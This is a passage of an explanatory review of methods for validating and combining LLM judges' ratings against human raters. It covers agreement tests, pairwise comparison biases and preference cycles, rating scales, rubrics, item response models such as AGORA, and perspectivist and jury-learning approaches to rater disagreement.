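Ties can make the test too easy. For factual consistency in SummEval, the majority score was 5 for 89% of summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral 7B passed on consistency because it was the only model that gave 5s about as often as people did. It passed on none of the other three criteria. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight to fix this.

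Trying many judges also makes a pass more likely. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated grading, tested about 56 combinations of model and prompt for each of 103 grading criteria. At least one combination passed for 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed. An evaluator who picks the best of 56 judges should test it again on new items.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same authors, works even when different people rate different items. It replaces one of three human ratings of each item with the judge's and checks whether alpha falls too far. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by 10%, so an alpha of 0.60 could fall to 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each case.

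One of the datasets, of labelled photographs, also had correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when a correct answer exists. But passing means little when people barely agree. In simulations, even a random judge began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

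### Is resembling people enough?

For some constructs, a judge that rates as people do is close to what an evaluator wants. Code is readable if readers find it readable, so a judge that predicts a typical reader's rating measures something close to readability, provided the panel is made up of the right readers.

A judge's resemblance to human raters is weaker evidence that its scores are right when the raters themselves can be wrong. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which both people and LLM judges preferred answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers were correct. A judge with this preference could agree well with a panel that shares it, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect shared errors.

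The result also depends on the panel. Narayanan's judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with SummEval's experts, compared with 0.76 between a single expert and the others. Its correlation with the crowdworkers was almost zero, compared with 0.62 between a single crowdworker and the others. The judge is therefore a rather weak substitute for an expert and cannot replace a crowdworker. Pooling ratings can hide such differences within a single panel. Omar and colleagues found four models that passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, but three of them failed when the test used only the ratings of Latinx raters.

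When raters disagree, these methods favour a middle rating. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority rating, or the mean if the scores are continuous. In the Thai bar examination dispute, no examiner gave the mean mark. An evaluator who wants to preserve the minority view needs to report how the ratings are distributed. If the examiners had given response sets, the evaluator would also know whether any of them considered a middle mark reasonable.

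A judge can also disagree with people about as much as they disagree with each other and still make different kinds of error. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to sort chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. On the hardest label, which has four options for what happens to the chatbot's original claim, the judge had a kappa of 0.52 with a person, almost the same as the 0.54 between two people. Yet when both people chose the same option, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. The 0.52 comes from 320 replies and the other two figures from a subset of 100, but the judge clearly made mistakes even on replies that people did not find difficult.

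A judge's errors are also more repeatable than people's. On the MNLI items where people's answers had an alpha of 0.04, Claude 3 Sonnet's repeated answers had an alpha of 0.93. This matters when a judge replaces a whole panel instead of one member, because averaging several people's answers cancels much of their error if they err independently, while averaging a judge's repeated answers cancels little.

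Some evidence of validity has to come from other tests, such as the one with small edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Judges in that test usually detected edits that made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that asserted the claim more strongly. Checking whether their scores matched typical ratings would not have revealed this. But the test still relied on human annotators to agree on the direction of each change, which is harder when they understand the construct differently.

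## Do comparisons, fewer levels or detailed rubrics solve the problem?

An evaluator who distrusts a judge's 3s and 4s can ask it which of two answers is better, give it a scale with fewer levels, or write a rubric that describes each rating in more detail. Each change can remove some of the disagreement between judges. But comparisons and shorter scales don't resolve disagreements about what the ratings should measure, and a rubric can resolve them only if the person writing it chooses one of the competing definitions.

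### Comparing instead of scoring

Comparisons remove differences in severity. If a judge scores two items by subtracting the same severity *s* from its assessments of them, *a* and *b*, the gap between the scores is (*a* − *s*) − (*b* − *s*) = *a* − *b*, which doesn't depend on *s*. A judge that bunches its scores in the middle of the scale will also pick the same winner as one that spreads them out, provided it can still tell the items apart.

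Comparisons don't help when judges use different criteria. A judge that takes relevance to mean coverage and one that penalises padding can still pick different winners. A leaderboard that pools both judges' votes can hide this disagreement.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces pairwise comparison to Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. It also describes the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into a ranking. The model gives each item a score for its latent quality, and an item with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^*b*). An item that is one point ahead therefore wins about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores don't measure whether any item is good. The model doesn't need every possible pair, which is useful because 100 answers make 4,950 pairs.

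*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tested whether judges compare more accurately than they score. Two Gemini models read 2,046 short descriptions of what a spacecraft did in a simulated moon landing. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs and ranked them in groups. The game's reward determined which description was better, and a tie counted as half right.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
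|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when scoring | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy when ranking | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy when comparing two | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with tied scores | 47% | 50% |

The stronger model, Flash, was better than Flash-Lite at ranking descriptions but worse at scoring them. It gave 1,005 of the 2,046 descriptions either a 0 or a 9, so half the pairs tied. When two descriptions were almost equally good, every format was close to chance.

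Some of the remaining errors were disagreements about what counts as a landing. When one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the judges agreed with the game on only 62% to 66% of pairs. In most of the timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs, but the game withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges had been told only that the craft should come to rest on the pad, and comparing two descriptions couldn't show them that the engines also had to be off.

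Switching from scores to comparisons can also change the winner. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models score and compare answers to the same questions. The two methods agreed most often for GPT-5-Chat, at 77.7% when the answers came from six models of very different ability. Its agreement rate fell to 41.5% when all the answers came from one model and so were closer in quality.

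### Preference cycles

A judge comparing answers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores could reproduce. In comparisons of long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Inconsistent comparisons can affect many items even when they are rare. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 SummEval articles. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But eight summaries make 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle.

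Random error on close calls would produce some cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a decision model, on pairs of political statements. Swapping the order of the statements changed the winner in 37% of the pairs on which JEV was least confident, and in none of the 12,103 pairs on which it was more than 95% confident. When JEV compared 80 responses with one another, only 639 of the 82,160 triples formed cycles.

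A judge can also produce a cycle without making any error. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on more of three criteria.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Three judges can produce the same cycle by majority vote, with judges in place of criteria. Adding up the scores would give each answer 6, so the judge would call it a three-way tie.

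*Voting with the Graph* (2025), which proposes a way to remove cycles, assumes that they are mostly random error but accepts that some may come from competing qualities such as accuracy and creativity. Evidence from outside text evaluation supports the explanation based on competing qualities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' choices, including those in moral dilemmas, were inconsistent in ways that random error around a single ordering couldn't explain.

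Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, so they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Changes of verdict when the answers swapped places fell by 16.1%, and contradictions in the overall ranking fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

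Allowing ties creates another kind of contradiction. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a judge as inconsistent if it ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. That may be too strict, because a judge that can't detect small differences would naturally do this when A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C.

Removing cycles doesn't necessarily make the ranking better. Gupta and Kumar removed them by reversing as few verdicts as possible, and agreement with people did not consistently improve. A judge that produces no cycles may also be measuring the wrong thing, since one that always picked the longer summary would never produce a cycle.

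### Length, position and tone

Length strongly influences comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, even though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. After the researchers made the models revise their summaries to a set length, the slightly longer summary won 57%.

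With length controlled, position mattered more. Swapping the two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. Adding an Equal option and making the judge consider each criterion separately reduced these inconsistencies by 44% to 65%. The Equal option serves much the same purpose as the Maybe option in a fully specified task.

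People are inconsistent too. In the study by Feng and colleagues, swapping the order of two similar answers changed the verdict for 25% of pairs when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them and 33% when graduate students did. The human figure also includes disagreement between people, because different students judged each order.

Tone can also sway a comparison. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had answers rewritten to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone. When the losing answer in an MT-Bench pair was rewritten this way, the judge's preference flipped about 35% of the time in comparisons but only 9% of the time with scores. In another test, the judges were asked to judge only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed them all. The judges gave the two answers the same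 score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

The formatting test is the stronger evidence, because tone was clearly irrelevant there. On MT-Bench, a more polite or confident answer could reasonably count as better. The judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, so newer ones may be less affected by tone.

These influences may affect scores less partly because scores are too coarse to register small differences. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that rate recorded speech, found that one judge gave louder versions of recordings the same scores as the originals but preferred the louder version in 59% of comparisons. Comparisons make a judge more sensitive to differences, whether or not those differences matter. This may explain why comparisons did better in Yu's experiment, where the descriptions differed in physical facts, and worse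 in the experiments of Tripathi and colleagues, where the answers differed only in style.

### Does a shorter scale help?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' average scores and the models' average scores. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

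| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale was best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but the choice of scale mattered much less than the task. The exceptions, STS-B and MT-Bench, could be due to chance, since each benchmark had only 25 items.

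This doesn't show that fewer levels are better, because raters could use fractions on all three scales. Someone who wanted to give 7 out of 10 could give 3.5 out of 5. The study tested the effect of changing the numbers at the ends of the scale. Those numbers shouldn't matter if raters simply convert one scale to another, but they also affected GPT-5-mini's scores in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

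The poor result for the 0–10 scale may also reflect the particular people in the study. The six men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while the six women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale than on the other scales.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) varied the number of levels more directly in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. Twelve judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time, using whole numbers from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Each prompt had one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. The scores clustered near the top, with preferred answers often averaging above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower. The table shows how often two of the judges gave the preferred answer a higher, equal or lower score than the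 rejected one.

| Judge | Scale | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Prometheus 7B | 1–5 | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% |
| Prometheus 7B | 1–10 | 34.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

For Llama, the longer scale broke ties mostly in favour of the preferred answer. For Prometheus, a small model trained specifically as a judge, it broke them about equally in both directions. Extra levels are therefore useful only if the judge can make finer distinctions. A shorter scale hides a weak judge's random choices by turning them into ties, but it also discards real differences that a better judge can detect.

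A pass/fail scale, which has the fewest possible levels, can rank AI systems correctly if a judge makes the same kinds of error with all of them. But the judge's severity still determines where it sets the threshold for a pass. *Autorubric* (2026) compared how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied the same yes/no criteria to research reports. They disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. In 452 of those, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet, so Gemini's overall pass rate was about 11 percentage points higher.

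### Repeated ratings and internal probabilities

A judge can be inconsistent with itself even when the scale has fewer levels. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models decide, three times each, whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. With only two possible answers, alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. For comparisons on MT-Bench, alpha was lower, from 0.27 to 0.56. Girrbach and colleagues ran each judge ten times and found that individual ratings matched the judge's most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time for the steadiest models and 40% to 50% for some others.

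Turning off random sampling makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. On the summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that Qwen 3 was right 79.2% of the time without sampling, 79.4% on average with sampling, and 80.6% by majority vote over three runs. Some variation can remain even without sampling. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites a test in which four judges, each run ten times at the least random setting, changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts, mostly on close calls.

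Girrbach and colleagues tried to avoid both random variation and ties by calculating scores from the model's internal workings. They used the probability-weighted average described earlier and, separately, the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether an answer was good. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict quality from a model's internal activations.

The two probability methods usually matched or beat ordinary 1-to-10 ratings at identifying the preferred answer, improving average accuracy by up to five percentage points. But the probability of "yes" worked poorly as a rating because it was usually close to 0 or 1. Probes could still extract useful information when a model's output probabilities were unreliable, as with Prometheus.

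A more precise score is not necessarily on a shared scale. A strict judge that gives a 3.4 instead of a 3 is still just as strict, and its score reflects the same idea of quality. A probe also learns whatever idea of quality is in its training labels.

### Do detailed rubrics bring judges closer to people?

A more detailed rubric can change what a judge looks for. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites work by Huynh and colleagues in which representative examples, more context and a separate request for each criterion tended to raise agreement between models and people, but more complicated rubrics lowered it. It also cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which concrete examples helped but additions written by a language model did harm.

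Scoring each criterion in a separate request may help. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which others it assesses at the same time.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a system called RULERS. It turns the rubric into a fixed procedure, ties scores to evidence in the text, and adjusts them to the human scale. Across four benchmarks, RULERS agreed with human scores more closely than other methods did in most cases, and rewording the rubric affected it less. Adding only the final adjustment to other methods didn't reliably produce the same benefit, so correcting for severity doesn't fully explain the improvement.

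Han and Kim's own experiment measured agreement between judges separately from agreement with people. Five judges from three companies applied rubrics that the researchers had split into small criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most and, as a control, the same number of other criteria.

On SummEval, having Claude rewrite the disputed criteria raised alpha between the judges by 0.069, from about 0.58. The control produced almost no improvement, so the choice of criteria mattered. But agreement with the human experts didn't detectably change (Kendall's correlation changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On two other benchmarks, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to count as an effect.

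The procedure may explain why the judges moved closer only to one another. The examples in the new rubrics came from items that all five judges had already passed or all five had failed, and no human ratings influenced the edits. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the five judges. The new wording may therefore have spelled out what the judges already had in common.

Human raters often know things that the rubric doesn't mention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that LLM judges agreed most closely with human raters when the description of a level referred to something visible in the text. They agreed less when understanding the description required background knowledge, such as what essays by language learners are normally like. Giving the judge that background might help more than giving it longer definitions.

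A judge may also depart from its rubric when it gives an overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' scores on the separate criteria explained between 10% and 74% of the variation in their overall verdicts, depending on the model. Random error or considerations outside the rubric could account for some of the rest. An evaluator can avoid this problem by calculating the overall score from the separate scores with a fixed formula.

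### Settling a dispute by decree

The Thai bar examiners disagreed about how to mark answers that reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the code. The Bar Council could end the dispute by adding a rule that such answers earn at most 2 out of 10, or a rule that they earn at least 6. If the examiners followed it, either rule would bring their marks much closer together, but the same answer would get a low mark under one and a much higher mark under the other. The gain in reliability is therefore not evidence that the rule is right.

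The existing regulation already settles one dispute this way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues explain that an answer with a correct conclusion but unusable reasoning scores 0 or 1, while an answer with a wrong conclusion but good reasoning scores 2 to 4. Examiners have to follow this rule even if they think reaching the right conclusion matters most.

This seems legitimate because the Bar Council is entitled to decide what its qualification requires, and candidates can read the regulation before the examination. A company can similarly decide what its customer service assistant must do and have judges check for it. The justification is weaker when an evaluator invents a rule for "helpfulness" and presents the scores as a measure of how helpful people find an answer. The evaluator has no authority to decide what the word means for everyone else, and people who use it differently may not realise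 that the rule excludes their view.

A rule can also be bad even if the right body makes it. Citations are easy to count consistently, but counting them would be a poor way to mark legal reasoning if candidates could earn points by listing sections they didn't understand. The evaluator should choose a rule that suits the test's purpose and then check whether judges can apply it, because starting with whatever judges find easy may change what the test rewards.

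Discussion between raters can have a similar effect to a written rule. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that SummEval's experts had a kappa of 0.413 in their first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.492. It rose to 0.713 in the second round, when the experts could see one another's scores. The higher figure doesn't show whether they corrected mistakes, settled on a shared interpretation or gave way to one another.

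Akarajaradwong and colleagues left out such a round because it would have erased the differences in interpretation they wanted to study. An evaluator who does want raters to reach a common standard can still keep the raters' original ratings, which show how much they disagreed.

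## Should disagreement be modelled away or reported?

When five judges rate the same summary, an evaluator can treat their ratings as imperfect measurements of one underlying quality and try to estimate it. They can instead report the ratings separately if they think some of the disagreement is worth knowing about. The better choice depends on why the judges differ.

### From averages to standardised scores

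In a plain average, a judge that spreads its scores widely has more influence on the ranking than one that bunches them, and a strict judge lowers the average of whatever it rates. Standardising corrects for both by subtracting a judge's mean from each of its scores and dividing the result by the judge's standard deviation. An 8 from a judge with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 becomes +1, and so does an 8.5 from a judge with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

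In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) tested how much adjusting scores for differences between judges changes a ranking. Twelve language models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10 without seeing who had written them. The judges differed markedly in severity, and the average correlation between two judges' scores was only 0.609. Yet standardising the scores moved no model by more than two places, and subtracting an estimate of each judge's severity moved none by more than one. The top five stayed the same under both adjustments.

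This is what one would expect when nearly every judge scores nearly everything. The exception is that models' scores for their own answers didn't count. A judge that is 2.2 points stricter than the other eleven therefore lowers each rival's average by 0.2 points but leaves its own alone. The choice of ranking rule seems to have mattered more than severity. When Margalit and colleagues turned the scores into pairwise wins and calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.755. (Elo ratings depend on the order in which the comparisons arrive, so some of that difference is an artefact.)

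Standardising assumes that judges scored answers of similar quality and are equally reliable. If one judge scored only mediocre answers, subtracting its mean hides that they were mediocre. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every judge's scores the same spread, so a judge that scores at random has as much influence as the others.

### Separate thresholds for each judge

The graded-response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, can deal with both problems. For each rating *k* above the lowest, it predicts the odds that a judge gives an item *k* or higher:

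log(odds) = *a*(*q* − *t*)

The item's quality is *q*, and the threshold, *t*, is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving *k* or higher. The discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality. The basic Rasch model describes each rater with a single severity score. Here each judge has a full set of thresholds, so it can be lenient about giving 4s but strict about giving 5s.

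Take two judges with a discrimination of 2 and these thresholds.

| Rating | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | −3 | −2 |
| 3 or higher | −2 | −1 |
| 4 or higher | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

The lenient judge's 4 covers qualities from about −1 to 1, and so does the strict judge's 3. If a summary has a quality of 0, the lenient judge has an 88% chance of giving it at least a 4 and a 12% chance of giving it a 5, so it gives exactly a 4 about 76% of the time. The strict judge gives the same summary exactly a 3 with the same probability. The two probabilities also match at every other quality, so the lenient judge's 4 and the strict judge's 3 are the same evidence about a summary's quality. If the lenient judge gave one summary a 4 and the strict judge gave another a 3, comparing the raw scores would put the first a point ahead even though the evidence for both is the same.

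The usual algorithm estimates the judges' thresholds from the ratings. It starts with a guess about the judges and uses it to estimate the quality of every item. It then finds the thresholds and discriminations that best explain the ratings, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

A judge's weight in the estimate is roughly proportional to the square of its discrimination, so other things being equal, a judge with a discrimination of 2 counts about 100 times as much as one with a discrimination of 0.2. When quality rises by one unit, the odds of a higher rating are multiplied by 7.4 for the first judge but only by 1.2 for the second.

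### How much better is this than averaging?

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the graded-response model to combine LLM judges' ratings without any human ratings. It also uses ratings on one criterion to help estimate another, since an incoherent summary is often less relevant too.

An older alternative, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, estimates a full confusion matrix for each judge. On a five-level scale, that requires 20 parameters per judge, compared with five in AGORA (four thresholds and a discrimination). Dawid–Skene also ignores the order of the scale's levels, so it does not use a judge's 4s to estimate how that judge uses 5s. Ahn proves that on scales with three to ten levels, Dawid–Skene almost always needs more items than a version of AGORA to reach the same accuracy, even when both models are correct.

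Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a set of ten models and compared the combined scores with human ratings. The benchmarks were SummEval (expert ratings only), Topical-Chat (360 chatbot replies) and WMT22 (19,725 passages translated from English into German). The table gives Spearman correlations, first for samples of 50 items and then for all items.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
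|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518, 0.543 | 0.715, 0.703 | 0.441, 0.434 |
| Average without the top and bottom ratings | 0.536, 0.558 | 0.718, 0.705 | 0.439, 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514, 0.561 | 0.702, 0.717 | 0.420, 0.438 |
| AGORA, thresholds only | 0.527, 0.551 | 0.713, 0.703 | 0.445, 0.435 |
| AGORA, thresholds and weights | 0.540, 0.564 | 0.723, 0.718 | 0.450, 0.439 |
| Full AGORA | 0.545, 0.568 | 0.728, 0.729 | 0.450, 0.439 |

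Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on all three benchmarks with 50 items, but with all the items it did better than the average and came within about 0.01 of AGORA. AGORA's advantage over averaging was small, at 0.005 to 0.027, but it did better than averaging in at least 95% of the panels on every benchmark. On SummEval, dropping each item's highest and lowest ratings achieved at least 60% of that gain.

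The thresholds, which allow for how each judge uses the scale, changed the correlation by only −0.002 to 0.009. Weighting the judges added another 0.004 to 0.015. AGORA's improvement therefore comes more from giving some judges less weight than from putting all the judges' scores on a common scale. Ahn also proves, in a simplified version of the model, that when the variation in the judges' reliability doubles, only about a quarter as many items are needed to beat the average. If all the judges are equally reliable, weighting them doesn't help.

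Weighting can do little to correct errors that the judges share. In Kohli's experiments, Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between real panels and panels of independent judges, even with access to the gold labels. The panels also did not perform meaningfully better than their best member.

### What the model takes quality to be

AGORA assumes that each item has a single level of quality on each criterion, that every judge's ratings tend to rise with it, and that judges' ratings are otherwise independent. The equations contain nothing specific to relevance or coherence, so the estimated quality is whatever the ratings have in common.

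Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, show that the quality an item response model estimates need not be what people mean by quality. They fitted the graded-response model to one judge at a time, using its ratings from four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then checked how much these changes affected the judge's measurements, and how much of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences between items (the marginal reliability). None of the seven judges passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on relevance, consistency and fluency in SummEval, but on coherence its sensitivity to wording was nearly three times the limit.

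LLM judges of AI-generated images had high marginal reliability, from 0.80 to 0.96, although they were very sensitive to wording. However, their scores barely correlated with people's. The judges' ratings closely tracked the quality that the model estimated, but this wasn't the quality people were rating.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether rescaling a judge would help. They grouped items by human score and looked at the judge's median estimated quality for each group. For summaries, the medians rose steadily with the human score, which they interpret as the judge and people rating the same construct on different scales. For images, the medians levelled off or fell in places, which suggests different constructs. The interpretation for summaries is less secure than the one for images, because the correlations between people's and judges' scores on text were only about 0.2 to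 0.5. A judge could follow people's ratings on average and still disagree with them about many items in ways that rescaling can't fix.

### What happens to a principled minority?

Suppose four judges rate relevance by coverage and a fifth rates it by concision. The standardised scores of each of the four correlate at 0.8 with the panel's common quality, and those of the fifth correlate at 0.2. In the simplest model with one quality, a judge with correlation *r* gets a weight proportional to *r*/(1 − *r*²), which is 2.22 for each of the four and 0.21 for the fifth. The fifth judge's share of the total weight falls from 20% in a plain average to about 2% in this model.

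A judge that disagrees with the others may be consistent and have good reasons for its ratings, but the model treats everything it doesn't share with them as noise. A judge that answered mostly at random could get the same weight. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If three judges rate by coverage and two by concision, and the two qualities are unrelated, the model should settle on coverage as the quality being measured. If one of the coverage judges were replaced with another concision judge, the model would settle on concision instead and treat coverage as noise.

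A simple correction for severity can misrepresent a minority view too. A correction calculated from all 15 answers in the Thai bar examination study would add about 1.65 points to each of examiner A's marks, treating a dispute about one missing citation as general strictness.

A majority of judges can also agree because they share a bias, and Ahn accepts that AGORA inherits any bias common to all of them. *CARE* (2026) tries to model shared biases, such as a preference for long or formal answers, but it scored below AGORA on all three of Ahn's benchmarks. Ratings alone can't reveal a shared bias, so *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) edits features of the answers, such as length, while trying to keep the quality the same, then uses the changes in each judge's scores to correct the panel. This reduced the average error by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods on tasks with continuous scores.

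The evaluator still has to decide which features should not affect the score. Length looks like a bias if relevance means coverage, but it is part of what the scale measures if relevance includes leaving out padding.

### Keeping the ratings apart

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should stop treating disagreement between raters as a defect in the data. They call this position perspectivism and distinguish weak and strong forms. Weak perspectivism means collecting many ratings of each item and then reducing them to one, as AGORA does. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the ratings while training and evaluating a model. The simplest way is to include each item in the training data once for every rating it received.

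Basile and colleagues extend their case beyond matters of taste, citing a study in which agreement on the grading of ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25. Raters can make mistakes, but they can also differ because an item legitimately belongs to several categories, or because what they are rating changes over time. Basile and colleagues don't recommend always keeping every rating, because this can make the data less reliable when competent people would agree on an answer.

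One way to keep the disagreement is to train a judge to predict the distribution of human ratings. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on only each item's most common rating, using two small open models. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the judge's probabilities exactly match the distribution of human ratings, and accuracy is how often the judge's most likely rating matched the most common human rating.

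| Training | MNLI: divergence | MNLI: accuracy | SummEval: divergence | SummEval: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 83.5% | 4.94 | 22.7% |
| Most common rating | 0.74 | 89.2% | 0.74 | 45.8% |
| Full distribution | 0.23 | 89.0% | 0.52 | 46.6% |

On MNLI, the two trained judges are equally good at predicting the majority label, but one is much better at predicting how many people will disagree with it. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would miss this difference.

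Without extra training, an LLM judge's own probabilities are a poor guide to how much people disagree. GPT-4o used this way had a divergence of 1.16 on MNLI and 2.82 on SummEval. Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason step by step tends to narrow the spread of its probabilities, although the prompt doesn't change how much people disagree.

The training needs several ratings per item, and most datasets have only one. Even five can be misleading, because if 60% of people would choose Yes, a random group of five has a 32% chance of a No majority. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their judges to tolerate small errors in the estimated distribution of human ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which adjusts a judge's internal activations instead of retraining it, also has to estimate that distribution from a limited number of ratings.

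### Who is on the jury?

A predicted distribution still does not show who disagrees. The SummEval ratings, for instance, pool experts with crowdworkers, so a judge could predict the overall spread perfectly without showing which group gave which ratings. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) made this criticism in *Jury Learning* and proposed modelling each rater individually.

Their data consisted of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts how each person would rate a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts whether a subscriber will like a film. It uses the comment's text, the person's other ratings, and details such as gender, race and political affiliation.

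The system's operator then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws many such juries from the raters, predicts each juror's score, averages the scores within each jury, and returns the median of those averages. It also shows how often juries with the same make-up would have reached a different verdict.

Suppose the model predicts that women would rate a comment 1.5 on average and men 0.7, and that the platform removes comments that score above 1. A jury of four women and eight men averages 0.97, so the comment stays up. With five women and seven men, the average is 1.03 and the comment comes down. The software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Gordon and colleagues call the changed jury a counterfactual jury.

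A standard model that makes one prediction per comment had an average error of 0.90 points. Jury learning, which predicts each rater individually, reduced this to 0.61. The standard model was worst for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65. Using only raters' demographic groups reduced the overall error to 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, so it would be a mistake to treat a demographic group as if it had one view.

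Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries in the analysis had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied. Using them changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of raters often mattered, but the study doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

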